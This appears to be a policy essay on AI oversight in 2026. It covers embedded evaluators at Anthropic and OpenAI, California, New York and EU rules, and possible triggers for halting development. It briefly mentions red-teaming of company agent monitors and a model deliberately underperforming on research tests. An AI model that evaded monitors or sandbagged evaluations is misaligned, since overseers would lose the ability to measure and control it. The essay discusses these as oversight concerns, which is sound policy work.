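In September 2026, Amodei and then Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Earlier arrangements were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to trust METR to disclose any removals.

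METR can at least disclose that a company has removed something under the approach it set out in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. But three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and it used that right heavily.

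Anthropic compares its arrangement with outside evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident inspectors at the largest banks, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, citing a TechCrunch report. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic let it in voluntarily. METR is also the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three. Groups in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, make narrower checks and need permission to publish.

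OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the access Altman promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less.

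GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators assess continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reports, which is a good reason to include the escalation route. The assessments should begin with how the company monitors its own agents, what it permits them to do, and how well aligned its models are.

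Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Cotra worries that this is premature, since companies seldom make claims clear enough to check. That seems true of claims about a model's inclinations, but less so of claims about safeguards. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new weaknesses. If a claim like "our monitor would catch an agent that tries this" is false, an outsider can sometimes demonstrate that within weeks.

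Paying evaluators is another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work itself, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie. METR avoids payment from the companies it assesses and says it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months. Few other groups could raise that much, so a law requiring developers to hire evaluators would need a neutral way to pay them, perhaps a levy that a regulator distributes.

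### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what thresholds they use and how they act on the results. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

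California's law doesn't set a threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. But the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that wrote "we will stop training if the score exceeds X" would have a legal duty to stop. It could still change the framework if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

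This gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements, and its older safety policy, which includes practices beyond those requirements, is a separate document. Under the new framework, OpenAI applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise from circumventing oversight. According to the list that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic was the first to write such a separate document, and its version contains no binding provisions on internal use. The fine is also small, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on its latest quarterly revenue.

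New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois has also followed California's approach with SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify*.

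The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to halt work on a model because of test results. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, based mostly on a model's abilities, and leave a safety margin. They must make a serious effort to elicit the model's full ability and, with some exceptions, involve independent evaluators. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

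None of these laws appears to name a test score at which a developer must stop. Even in Europe, the company chooses the levels and makes the judgement, although the European Commission can question it and demand that the company restrict or withdraw a model. Legislatures probably can't do more for now, because a score written into a statute in early 2025, when the best time horizons were about an hour, would have been obsolete before it took effect.

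Federal bills in the United States take a similar approach. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would have developers explain how they review risks before using a model internally and send confidential reports to the Department of Commerce. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. The model's ability would trigger a duty to tell the government, but the developer could keep training. Mowshowitz thinks a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and he notes how much state law it would have overridden. Calvin objects that the draft also seems to set a very high bar for the government to block a model.

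### Other triggers for a restriction

A restriction doesn't have to depend on a test. The main alternatives differ in how early they warn of danger and how closely they track it.

| Trigger | When a signal comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Loose link to what the model can do |
| Tests of the model | During and after training | A low score may hide an ability or an inclination |
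| Measured research speed | Months after the change | Needs inside data and covers only one danger |
| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Too late for the first victim |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is better for deciding which developers must run tests than for deciding which must stop development. A developer knows it in advance, an outsider can roughly check it from chips and electricity, and a model can't fake it. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount fell to a third each year, a model trained just below a fixed limit two years after it was set would be as capable as one trained with nine times the limit at the start. According to METR, compute also didn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic,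 so the change might not have shown up under a limit on compute growth.

To detect whether AI is speeding up its own development, measuring the pace of research has an advantage over testing models because it measures the effect directly. Rodriguez explains the danger in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Each new model does more of the work on the next, which arrives sooner and leaves less time to check that it is safe. A model could deliberately underperform on a research test and still be useful enough in daily work for the speed-up to show. However, METR's public estimate of the speed-up relies heavily on test scores, so errors in the tests carry over. The measurement also comes late, and a delay of months matters most when development is accelerating.

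Incidents persuade people more than anything else. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks that the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did the most to build support in Congress for action on AI. But a rule that halted a company after every reported incident would punish the companies that look hardest for incidents and report them. Such a rule would need to come with a duty to report and heavier penalties for concealment. It would also need to count near misses, or it would take effect only after somebody was hurt.

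A law restricting development would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats won at least 250 and 56 seats in November. Wiblin expects Congress to reach those numbers only after another incident at least as shocking as the last. He therefore wants people to draft the legislation now, because otherwise politicians who know much less about AI may write it within weeks of a disaster, when voters are furious and want the companies punished.
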